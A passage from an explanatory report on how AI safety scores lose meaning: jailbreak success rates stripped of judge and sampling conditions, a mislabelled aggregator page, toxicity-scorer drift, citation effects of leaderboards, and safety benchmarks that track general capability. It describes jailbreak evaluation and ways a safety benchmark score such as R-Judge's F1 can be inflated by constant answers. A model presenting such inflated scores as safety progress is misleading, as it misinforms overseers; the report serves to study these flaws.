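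Many results reach a site because a person or a program has copied them out of a paper, and most papers contain far more results than a leaderboard uses. One team recorded the best results from 43 machine learning papers, 295 in all. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *METALEAD*, later recorded every experimental result in the same papers and found 3,568, so the leaderboard version had kept about 8% of them. More than half of the full set, 1,919 results, were for baselines, the existing methods that authors test for comparison.

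Keeping only the best results is a deliberate choice that suits readers who want to know the state of the art, but in safety research it can remove the evidence that a score is fragile. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, measured very different success rates for the same attack on Claude Haiku when they used two different judges. A site that kept only the higher rate would not show how much the result depends on the judge.

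Timmer and colleagues reviewed five earlier datasets for training or testing extraction software, all of which kept only the best results. Four recorded just the task, dataset, metric and score, and the fifth added the method. A program could therefore reproduce every entry perfectly without recording which judge was used. METALEAD adds the training data and each result's role in the paper, such as baseline or proposed method, but it has no field for the judge either.

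Programs have also struggled to copy the few fields they were meant to collect. When Singh and colleagues gave language models passages from the right papers in 2024, GPT-4 recovered about 25% of the methods on a leaderboard, and only about 13% of the scores it supplied were correct. Some of the errors came from the tool that read the papers, which handled tables badly, and from the search step, which missed relevant passages. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the agents that build leaderboards today perform.

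Singh and colleagues also raised a problem that better models won't necessarily solve. They had to trust Papers with Code to link each score to the right paper, even when the score came from another paper that had used the method as a baseline. If a team reruns an old attack with a new judge, and a site files the result under the paper that introduced the attack, a reader who follows the link will find the conditions of a different test.

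### Two meanings of ASR

Some errors put the wrong papers on a page. OpenTrain AI, a company that supplies human evaluators, runs an index that sorts papers by metric. Its page *Jailbreak Success Rate In CS.AI Papers* (2026) covers 13 papers and lists DROP as their "frequently cited benchmark". DROP is a reading test unrelated to jailbreaks, in which models answer questions about short passages, often by counting or doing arithmetic. Only one of the 13 papers supposedly mentions DROP, and that paper is about translating Nepali speech into English.

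This is almost certainly a matching error, and probably two. Researchers shorten "attack success rate" to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition. Five of the eight papers on the page's suggested reading list are about speech, including the first four, so the site's software apparently matched the wrong meaning. The software works from abstracts, which often report a drop in accuracy or quality, and it may have matched the ordinary word "drop" to the name of a benchmark. The only other benchmark on the page is "Retrieval", from a paper on the security of systems that retrieve documents. This looks like the same kind of mistake.

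Anyone who opens a paper on Bengali speech will notice the problem at once, but a program that collects data from the page might not detect it, especially since the page lists all 13 papers as reporting a jailbreak success rate.

OpenTrain AI's *Safety & Risk Metric Papers* (2026), a related page with 22 papers, lists AdvBench as its leading benchmark, which is more plausible, though again only one paper uses it. The page gives 10 of 22 papers as 83.3% and 7 of 22 as 58.3%, but these percentages would be right for a total of 12. Its table of safety research also includes a paper on recognising speech about basketball.

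That table has columns for metrics, benchmarks, type of evaluation and quality controls. A reader can see that a paper used a language model as judge, but not which model, what the threshold was or which model the researchers attacked. All ten rows are marked "Not reported" under quality controls. According to an explanation further down the page, the site's software uses only abstracts and other basic information, so the label means that it found no controls there. The full paper may describe them at length.

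### Toxicity scores that went out of date

A safety score can also become misleading even if no entry in its row changes. Google's Perspective API rates how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Google retrained the underlying model from time to time, sometimes without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affected published results by rescoring old texts.

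RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them in a toxic way. In the version published in 2020, 21,744 of the openings counted as toxic. In February 2023, only 11,676 did, although the text was the same.

The team then rescored the replies of 37 models in Stanford's HELM table, which was only about six months old. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved. Many of these were from Cohere, the researchers' employer, but that doesn't affect the changes further down the table.

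HELM tested every model in the same way and named the judge, but the table mixed verdicts from different versions of that judge because Stanford had added models at different times. If the table had included scoring dates, readers could have seen that the versions might differ. Every Eval Ever has a field for the test date, but contributors to the July 2026 review noted that results copied from other sites often lack that date.

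Old scores can pass from one paper to the next in the same way. The 2021 paper that introduced DExperts, a method for making models less toxic, published toxicity scores for several methods. In late 2022, the paper on a newer method, UDDIA, used those scores as baselines for its own result of 33.2%. The measure was expected maximum toxicity, which is the score of the most toxic of 25 replies to each prompt, averaged across prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the replies a few months later, UDDIA's result fell to 23.6%. Other methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to most of them than it had in the published comparison. Newer versions of the scoring service generally gave lower scores to the same text, so a recently scored method had an advantage over baselines from an older paper.

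Researchers found the problem by rescoring with Perspective API, which will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. From January 2027, anyone comparing a new model's toxicity with an old model's will have to score both with a different tool, so they will need the old model's replies as well as its score.

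### How a number becomes a fact

An attack success rate depends on more test conditions than a toxicity score does, so more of them can be left out when it is reported elsewhere. The table uses the rate of 0.89 that Huang, Gupta and colleagues published for Generation Exploitation to show how this could happen, because Chouldechova and colleagues later documented how the team had arrived at it. The table starts with the real paper and then shows how much of the test would fit into the fields of the old Papers with Code record. The two later papers in the table are invented.

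| Where the number appears | What a reader learns | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | The attack reached 0.89 on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, with 392 replies per request and a scoring model that chose one for the judge | – |
| Row on an aggregator site | Generation Exploitation, the dataset, "attack success rate", 0.89 and a link | Number of replies, sampling settings, the choice of one reply, the judge and perhaps the target model |
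| Comparison table in a later paper | "Generation Exploitation: 89%", next to attacks that had one try | The dataset and the link to the full conditions |
| Introduction to a survey | "Attacks succeed on 89% of harmful requests" | The name of the attack and any sign that the figure comes from a single test |

A contributor could prevent some of this with a more detailed row name, but the format doesn't require one. The number stays correct to two decimal places at every step. Only the sentence at the last step is plainly false, and whoever wrote it may never have seen the test conditions that would show why.

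A score loses its test conditions as people copy it, until it reads as a general fact. This could be called metric laundering, though the term is not established, because repeated copying hides where a score came from, as laundering does with money. Authors can do this without meaning to.

A single citation can lose the conditions behind a result. Timmer and colleagues argue that biased reporting is a serious problem in machine learning, and support this with a 2024 finding by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim that 79% of papers compare their methods only with weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim studied only papers that use machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. They calculated the 79% from 76 of those papers, all of which claimed to beat a standard method. Timmer and colleagues' citation omits both the field and how the papers were selected.

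*How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009) documents a similar process in medicine. The neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations dealing with the belief that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. Authors tended to cite the studies that supported this belief and ignore those that weakened it. Reviews and other papers with no new data then repeated the claim, which made the body of evidence look larger than it was. Some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for government research grants.

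The comparison is limited because Greenberg studied a single belief in one medical field, where the main problem was that authors ignored contrary evidence. In metric laundering, the original measurement may be sound, but the limit on where it applies is lost. Greenberg's case still shows that a claim can gain authority through repetition alone, even when any reader could look up the original studies.

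An aggregator site would make such a history harder to reconstruct. Greenberg could follow the belief from paper to paper because the authors had cited one another. A researcher who copies an attack success rate from a site can cite only the original paper. The reference list then looks the same as if the researcher had read the paper and checked the judge.

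## Whether being listed changes what gets cited

Reference lists can't show how many citations come from aggregator sites. Researchers can compare papers that were easy to find with papers that weren't, but sites may tend to list the better papers, which would attract more citations anyway. No published study appears to have measured how being listed affects a safety paper's citations. The closest evidence comes from a study of safety benchmarks and from research on other things that help a paper get noticed, such as public code, recommendations on social media and a lucky place in a daily list.

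### What highly cited safety benchmarks have in common

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked why some safety benchmarks are cited more than others. They searched for every benchmark on three topics that was released between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. They found 12 on jailbreaks, 13 on hallucination (false statements that sound correct) and 6 on prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that misleads the model. For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics.

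Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so the team used a daily rate that leaves out authors' citations of their own work:

citation density = citations by other researchers ÷ days since release

Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours. When their results differed, the team kept the better one. The testing took more than 220 hours of work. The published percentages imply that 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes, nine ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had no code.

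The repairs could also affect later results. OpenAI had changed the software library that most of the benchmarks used, and six of the 27 public repositories weren't properly set up for the change. One tester rewrote the affected code using OpenAI's instructions, while the other added workarounds. Two papers could therefore cite the same benchmark after running different versions of it.

Citations were most closely related to the authors' reputation. The rank correlation between a benchmark's citation density and the highest h-index among its authors was 0.71. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Benchmarks with code that ran also had a higher citation density than those without accessible code. A difference this large would be rare if the two groups were really alike (p = 0.004), but the comparison seems to involve only 21 benchmarks with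 working code and seven without any. Benchmarks whose code needed repairs had no significant advantage.

Neither an automated checker's code quality scores nor the frequency of updates correlated significantly with citations. When the team surveyed 42 safety researchers, 20 said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper, though some may have meant code that works rather than code that is well written.

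Chu and colleagues don't claim that reputation causes citations. Famous researchers may get attention for whatever they publish, or they may do better work, and the team had no measure of scientific quality that could distinguish between these explanations.

As a rough measure of visibility, the team also counted how often each benchmark appeared among the first 50 Google results for searches on its topic. In an analysis with seven other factors, this count had no significant relationship with citations (p = 0.339). With eight factors and only 31 benchmarks, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, and the team calls it exploratory. In the survey, 31 of the 42 researchers thought that search visibility affects a paper's influence.

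The benchmark papers didn't have a significantly higher citation density than the others (p = 0.309), though leaderboards might be expected to bring them extra citations by naming the benchmark at the top of every table. They averaged 31 citations, compared with 48 for the rest, probably because a few very popular papers raised the second figure. The benchmark papers did tend to have more stars on GitHub, where most researchers share code and users can star projects they like.

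The difference between stars and citations is a little surprising. Across AI research, *GitScholar* (2026) found that a paper's reception on GitHub in the first week or two predicts its later citations at least as well as its authors' reputation does. Among the safety benchmarks, stars per day and citations per day were moderately correlated (0.47). Neither result shows that attention on GitHub causes citations, because a useful paper tends to attract both.

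The way Chu and colleagues found their papers is the main limitation for judging the effect of a listing. They took the comparison papers from four curated reading lists on GitHub, which also included all 31 benchmarks, and the links to code from Papers with Code. They acknowledge that their results describe differences within highly visible research. If a listing typically raised a paper from two citations to 20, the study could not have detected the increase, because it had no unlisted papers for comparison.

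The measure of code availability may also partly reflect listing. If Papers with Code had missed a benchmark's repository, the team could have recorded the benchmark as having no code. The team believes such errors were rare, and found only three wrong links among the 198 it checked. But even one or two missed repositories would matter in a group of seven.

### Does public code bring citations?

Much larger studies have also found that papers with code get more citations. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined 55,377 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. It used a language model to find links to code in the papers themselves, so its result doesn't depend on Papers with Code. Papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without.

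All of these papers had passed review at a selective conference, which removes the weakest work, but the comparison doesn't otherwise account for differences in quality. Strong research groups may be more likely both to share code and to write influential papers. The three researchers describe their result as a correlation. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found a similar pattern at NeurIPS and two robotics and control conferences, and has the same weakness.

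Edward Raff used a more direct test of quality, which was whether he could reimplement a paper without looking at its authors' code. He had tried this with 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) compared the papers' citation rates, controlling for features such as the number of tables and whether the paper appeared at a workshop. Papers that Raff could reproduce had higher citation rates, and so did papers with public code. However, Raff had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, and the analysis explained only about a third of the variation in citations.

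A few highly cited papers can also distort an average. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2026) examines papers from a Brazilian AI conference. Among papers at least three years old, the 208 that shared code or data averaged 12.5 citations, compared with 7.2 for the other 486. The median was 4 in both groups. Most of the difference seems to come from the paper on BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model, which has 1,008 citations. Without that paper, the 12.5 average would fall to about 7.7.

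Comparing similar papers gives a smaller effect than comparing averages. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Goyal and colleagues that matched papers on other characteristics and estimated that creating a GitHub repository raises citation rates by about 20%. That study covers different papers, but it suggests that much of the twofold difference arises because papers with code differ from other papers in ways that also affect citations.

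### Papers that popular curators share

Public code makes a paper more useful as well as easier to find. A social media recommendation changes only how many people see the paper, so it is more like a listing.

*AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied papers shared on X by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two popular accounts that regularly post new machine learning papers. The study included posts that linked to Hugging Face's paper pages. Half of the posts came within a day of a paper's release.

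The team matched each shared paper with one from the same year and the same conference or journal that neither account had shared. The pairs also had similar topics, numbers of authors and author reputations. Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

The curators might still have picked the better paper of each pair. The team checked this with peer reviewers' scores, which were available for 939 of the 7,222 unique pairs, and found no significant difference. It also used the scores to adjust its estimate of the effect:

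effect = (highly cited share − highly rated share) for shared papers − the same difference for matched papers

Suppose 60% of shared papers and 40% of matched papers are highly cited, and reviewers rated 52% of the shared papers and 48% of the matched papers highly. The gap in the share of highly cited papers is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 4-point gap in ratings leaves an adjusted effect of 16 points, or (60 − 52) − (40 − 48).

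Before this adjustment, shared papers in the real data were 19 points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced the estimates, but all remained significantly above zero.

This accounts for paper quality better than the studies of public code do, but only if review scores capture what makes researchers cite a paper. Reviewers may reward rigour, while curators may be good at spotting papers that many people will use. Adjusting for review scores could also remove part of the posts' effect on citations, since some reviewers may have seen the posts before scoring the papers.

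A randomised trial avoids this difficulty because researchers choose which papers to promote at random. In one such trial, reported in Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research 'fail to boost citations'*, articles that the researchers shared on X got more than twice as much traffic there as the others but only about 12% more citations. The researchers calculated that they would have needed almost 4,000 articles to tell whether a difference of this size was real. Promotion may therefore still have a modest effect, though probably a smaller one than the matched comparisons suggest. A blog post, *Promoted papers keep pulling ahead* (2026), cites another randomised trial, by Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, in which promoted papers were still gaining an advantage after three years.

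### One day at the top of a list

Physicists have used the order of new papers on arXiv to separate luck from quality without running a trial. arXiv is a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and many physicists use it to follow new research. Each weekday, it publishes a list of new papers in roughly the order they arrived after a 4 p.m. deadline in the eastern United States. The order is visible only briefly, but Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers at the top later had about twice as many citations as those further down.

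Some authors deliberately submit just after the deadline to get a high place, and they may do this with their best work. In a second study, Dietrich (2008) used submission times to identify them. Papers in the first three places averaged 34.4 citations if they had arrived within five minutes of the deadline and 26.2 if they had arrived more than 90 minutes after it. Papers in places 26 to 30 averaged 22.0. The later papers were almost certainly in the top three by chance, so their advantage of about 19% over places 26 to 30 estimates the effect of visibility alone. The papers submitted right after the deadline had an advantage of about 56%.

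Dietrich included only authors in North and South America, because Europeans had to submit late in the evening to reach the top of the list. A paper that arrives 90 minutes late can usually reach the top three only on a day with few submissions, when every paper may get more attention. Some of the 19% could therefore come from the shorter list.

Haque and Ginsparg (2009) repeated the analysis with different methods and added two areas of particle physics. (Ginsparg founded arXiv.) The table shows how much higher median citations were for papers listed first than for papers lower down.

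| Area | All papers in first place | Papers there by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% |

Chance accounts for a larger share of the advantage here than in Dietrich's study, partly because the table covers only first place. Astrophysics papers that reached any of the top three places by chance had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for those in places 10 to 40.

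*Understanding the impact of the alphabetical ordering of names in user interfaces* (2020) cites a similar finding by Feenberg and other economists, that position in a list of new working papers affected both downloads and citations. But being listed first helps only if readers start at the top. *Last but not Least* (2010), a follow-up by Haque and Ginsparg, found that about 85% of the computer scientists who read arXiv's daily lists on the web saw them in reverse order.

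Dietrich thinks researchers cite the papers at the top of the list for good reasons but overlook relevant papers further down. Randomizing the list's order for each reader would spread attention more evenly, but people would still miss papers because there are too many to read. The same argument could apply to an aggregator site.

These studies suggest that a simple correlation between leaderboard rank and citations would exaggerate the effect of rank. A method reaches the top of a leaderboard because of its score, and other researchers have reason to cite a high-scoring method wherever they find it. *CITECHOICE* (2026) shows how large the exaggeration can be in AI search, where a language model reads several documents and cites some of them. Models cited the first document 42.3 percentage points more often than the fifth. But when the researchers replayed searches with the order of two documents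 changed, placing a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points. A further test with 56 pairs found no effect. The 42.3-point and 7.9-point figures come from different sets of documents, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

### What the closure of Papers with Code could show

The site's closure in July 2025 removed all its leaderboards at once, regardless of the quality of the papers on them. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. No paper posted on arXiv since then appears to have used the closure to study citations, though most of the necessary data is public.

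A study could compare safety papers that had a result in one of the leaderboards with papers of the same age and on the same topics that had none. Papers with only a link to their code should form a third group, because readers can still find them through Hugging Face.

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) notes that Hugging Face accepts results only for models publicly available on its site, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. Results for attacks on closed models therefore no longer have an obvious place to be listed.

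Researchers could match the papers by topic, conference and author reputation, as Weissburg and colleagues did. They could also compare listed and unlisted papers by the same authors. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) used this approach to study where language researchers publish. Papers at general machine learning conferences had about 75% more citations than similar papers at language conferences. To check whether better-known researchers' preference for the general conferences alone explained the difference, the study also looked at 4,015 authors who had published at both kinds.

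Listed papers probably had more citations to begin with, so a study should compare proportional changes:

relative change = (listed papers' citation rate after ÷ before) ÷ (unlisted papers' citation rate after ÷ before)

Suppose the listed papers fall from 2.0 new citations a month to 1.5, while the unlisted papers fall from 1.0 to 0.8. Both rates fall because the papers are getting older. The relative change is 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.94, which suggests that losing the leaderboards reduced the listed papers' new citations by about 6%. Subtracting one decline from the other would make the loss look larger because the listed papers started with more citations a month.

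This comparison works only if citation rates for listed and unlisted papers would have followed the same trend had the site stayed open. Researchers could check whether the two rates moved together before the site closed in July 2025. They could also repeat the calculation as if the site had closed a year earlier. If listed papers seemed to lose citations then too, something other than the closure would be responsible.

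The two surviving archives show which papers had leaderboard entries. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, has citation records, and GitHub has data on stars; Chu and colleagues used both. Their four reading lists could supply papers that never had a leaderboard entry, although the lists would have given all of those papers some visibility.

Several other changes around the same time would complicate the results.

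| What else changed | Why it matters | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face redirected the old address to its own index | Some papers stayed easy to find | Analyse papers with only code links separately |
| Wizwand added similar leaderboards in December 2025, and paperswithcode.co followed in May 2026 | Some papers were listed again | Concentrate on the first months |
| Conferences grew, and a smaller share of papers came with code | The number and type of citing papers changed | Measure each paper's share of all citations on its topic |
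| Researchers used more AI tools to find and cite papers | The tools may favour certain papers | Match papers by their citations before the closure |

According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS accepted 4,037 papers in 2024 and 5,290 in 2025. Their counts imply that the share of papers with training code fell from 47% to 36%.

The effect of AI tools is harder to remove. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave language models sets of real papers with information about their status hidden, and let them cite only a few, which makes it possible to measure whether models prefer certain papers even when they can't see who wrote them. If models prefer the same papers that Papers with Code tended to list, growing use of AI could hide the effect of the closure.

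Timing may be the most serious problem. The months before Wizwand's new leaderboards appeared are the cleanest period to study, but many papers published in those months were written before the closure. Papers presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, for example, had been submitted in the spring. A study could instead date papers by their first arXiv posting, which is usually closer to when they were written. GitHub stars would respond even faster, but they may not track citations, since the safety benchmarks had more stars than other papers but not significantly more citations.

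There may also be too few safety papers to detect an effect. Detecting an effect half as large generally takes about four times as many papers. If almost 4,000 articles are needed to detect a 12% difference, a study of the 413 papers in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* could reliably detect only a difference of about 37% or more. This estimate is rough because the trial on X covered different articles, and comparing each paper with its own past would reduce some of the noise. A study of all machine learning would have far more data, but safety papers might not follow the general pattern.

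Even a good study of the closure would measure what papers lose when a listing disappears, which may be much less than they gain when it first appears. Papers on arXiv benefited for years from one day near the top of a list. If leaderboards work the same way, papers listed before July 2025 had already received most of the benefit. Researchers would then need to test whether top-scoring methods published after the closure gained citations more slowly than similar methods had before it.

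The sites that replaced Papers with Code could test more directly whether being listed changes what gets cited. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) found that computer science papers posted on arXiv before a conference accepted them had 65% more citations the following year than those posted afterwards. Because better papers might be posted earlier, it proposed a trial in which conference organisers would randomly choose which willing authors posted early. An aggregator site could similarly list a random half of its new safety papers immediately and the rest six months later. In the meantime, it would need to tell readers that its leaderboards were missing some results.

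## Whether the pursuit of top scores changes which safety research gets done

If being listed on an aggregator site brings a paper more citations, researchers have a reason to write papers that such sites can list. Critics of leaderboards fear that safety researchers concentrate on whatever is easy to score, that much of this work raises scores without making models safer, and that aggregator sites help cause both problems. Each claim needs its own evidence, because researchers could concentrate on easily scored tests that still measure safety well, and they could do so for reasons unrelated to any site.

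### What 210 safety benchmarks test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them with a grid from risk management, based on whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with preset triggers | 170 | 81% | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
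| New forms of known risks | 33 | 16% | An automated search for new prompts |
| Documented problems that safety tests usually ignore | 5 | 2% | Data unlike what the model was trained on |
| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 | 1% | Herding among models that interact |

Most of the benchmarks also use simple scoring. Pass or fail rates are the main or only measure in 79% of them, and 89% use a fixed set of test items. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. About two-thirds test single exchanges, although real conversations are often longer.

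A pass rate can make unequal problems look alike. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each category of request by how often it comes up in real use:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm made up about 0.05% of real queries, and sexual content 5.93%. By the formula, the model would give an unsafe answer about self-harm once in roughly 91,000 queries and an unsafe sexual answer once in roughly 110. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Raising the refusal rate by one point would prevent over 100 times as many unsafe answers for sexual content as for self-harm, but either change would raise the overall score equally if the benchmark has the same number of requests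 in each category. The calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than one involving sexual content.

These counts fit the idea that safety work concentrates on what is easy to score, and the review describes most prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". But a fixed test almost has to start from a known risk, so the figure of 170 is partly a result of the benchmark format. Researchers also look for unforeseen behaviour by letting experts explore a model freely, and a review of benchmarks won't count that work. The review weights every benchmark equally, however many papers use it. Yu and colleagues treat the exact numbers as indicative because people coded the benchmarks by hand.

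### What safety papers study

Counting papers shows more directly which research gets done. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about AI safety. Silva mainly argues that the field neglects harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 abstracts mentions. Silva defines safety narrowly and counts most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety.

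Some of the results support the critics. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of the safety papers, compared with 68.5% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people, and even fewer draw on deployed systems. Just 28 papers in total cover controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, which are subjects that are hard to reduce to a score or that few outsiders can test. That total probably understates the work, because Silva left out workshops and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and companies publish some of this research in their own reports.

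Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject, at 35% of the safety papers, but it doesn't fit the critics' account so well. Another team left it out of a 2024 survey of safety benchmarks because it had no well-established ones. Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment training, which have many benchmarks, make up 19% and 18%.

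The mix of topics also changed as the field grew. The paper counts below follow from Silva's percentages, so those for 2025 are approximate.

| Topic group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (417 papers) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (770 papers) |
| Agent foundations | 18% (6 papers) | 0.6% (8 papers) |
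| All safety papers | 34 papers | 1,282 papers |

Agent foundations is theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason and act, and it produces few results that fit in a table. The number of papers on it hardly changed, although Silva describes it as having almost disappeared. The rest of the field grew, with most new work going to attacking and constraining language models. Its share seems to have fallen more because newcomers chose other subjects than because theorists gave up theirs. The early percentages are very rough because there were only 34 papers in total in 2020, so a single paper moves a share by three points.

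None of this shows whether safety papers concentrate on a few benchmarks within each topic, as papers in other areas of machine learning had done by 2020. Every Eval Ever includes 2,273 benchmarks, so researchers seem to have plenty to choose from, but most researchers could still be using the same few.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Crowding matters less if the popular scores measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 chat models, including Llama 3 70B, to see whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability.

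They began with scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which they rescaled so that each had an average of 0 and the same spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 on which the models differed most:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled score on a test and w is the test's weight. The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. For each safety benchmark, the team calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their safety scores, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model. The team treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

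| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of models that outperform people, using questions on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without bias | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with the GCG attack | Resisting a jailbreak | −0.28 |
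| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, then report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a bias test with two versions, only one of which gives enough information to answer the question. That version mainly tests reading, and its correlation with capability was 0.77. BBQ included it for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

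Sometimes the problem lies in the formula for the score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure of this, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

For a model that always states the same confidence and is right with probability p, the refinement part of the Brier score is p × (1 − p). Suppose one model is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, and another is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21. Lower is better, so the more accurate model wrongly appears to be better calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that kept only the calibration error.

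Jailbreak tests, which fill many tables on aggregator sites, did not have this fault, since more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly worse. Ren and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the tests good, because random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

A safety score that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions may really be safer in that respect. But the correlation means that the score can improve without any safety research. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing methods on the same model, though Ren and colleagues warn that such practices fade. In image recognition, early work on robustness used measures that adjusted for general ability, and later papers went back to measures that didn't.

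### Answering "unsafe" every time

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, carried out similar checks on four benchmarks for AI agents, with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

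Let π be the share of records that are unsafe, which is 0.527. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. It is right only when a record happens to be unsafe, so its precision is π. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π) = 1.054 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models with usable results did worse than a constant answer, which labels every record the same way. Their F1 scores were between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and about 55% of the unsafe ones (the second figure is calculated from its other scores), yet its F1 was 0.702, barely better than the constant answer's. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, separates them properly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for the constant answer.

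The same formula shows how a developer could raise the score without improving the model. If a model flags records at random with probability q, its precision is still π and its recall is q, so F1 is 2πq ÷ (π + q). Raising q from 0.5 to 1, which means flagging every record, lifts F1 from 0.51 to 0.69. A monitor that did this would stop every action an agent took, and people would soon turn it off.

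Whether R-Judge looks like a test of capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, metrics calculated from the same answers had very different correlations with MMLU: 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy, and only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

A model can also score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries the task and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. It also had the second-lowest score on a hard science test and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records. Its high safety score may therefore be partly due to incompetence.

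AgentHarm still seems to measure something besides knowledge. After adjusting for MMLU and the science test, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and those on a separate jailbreak test. Some agreement is expected, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The estimate is also uncertain, since it comes from 19 models and has a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. A small sample had already misled the team once, when they found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

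Both studies show that a score can rise without any gain in safety. Neither followed researchers who were trying to raise a score, so they can't show how often this happens. A direct test would compare a model's gain on the target benchmark after such an effort with its gain on safety tests that its developers hadn't seen.

### Other reasons to choose the same topics

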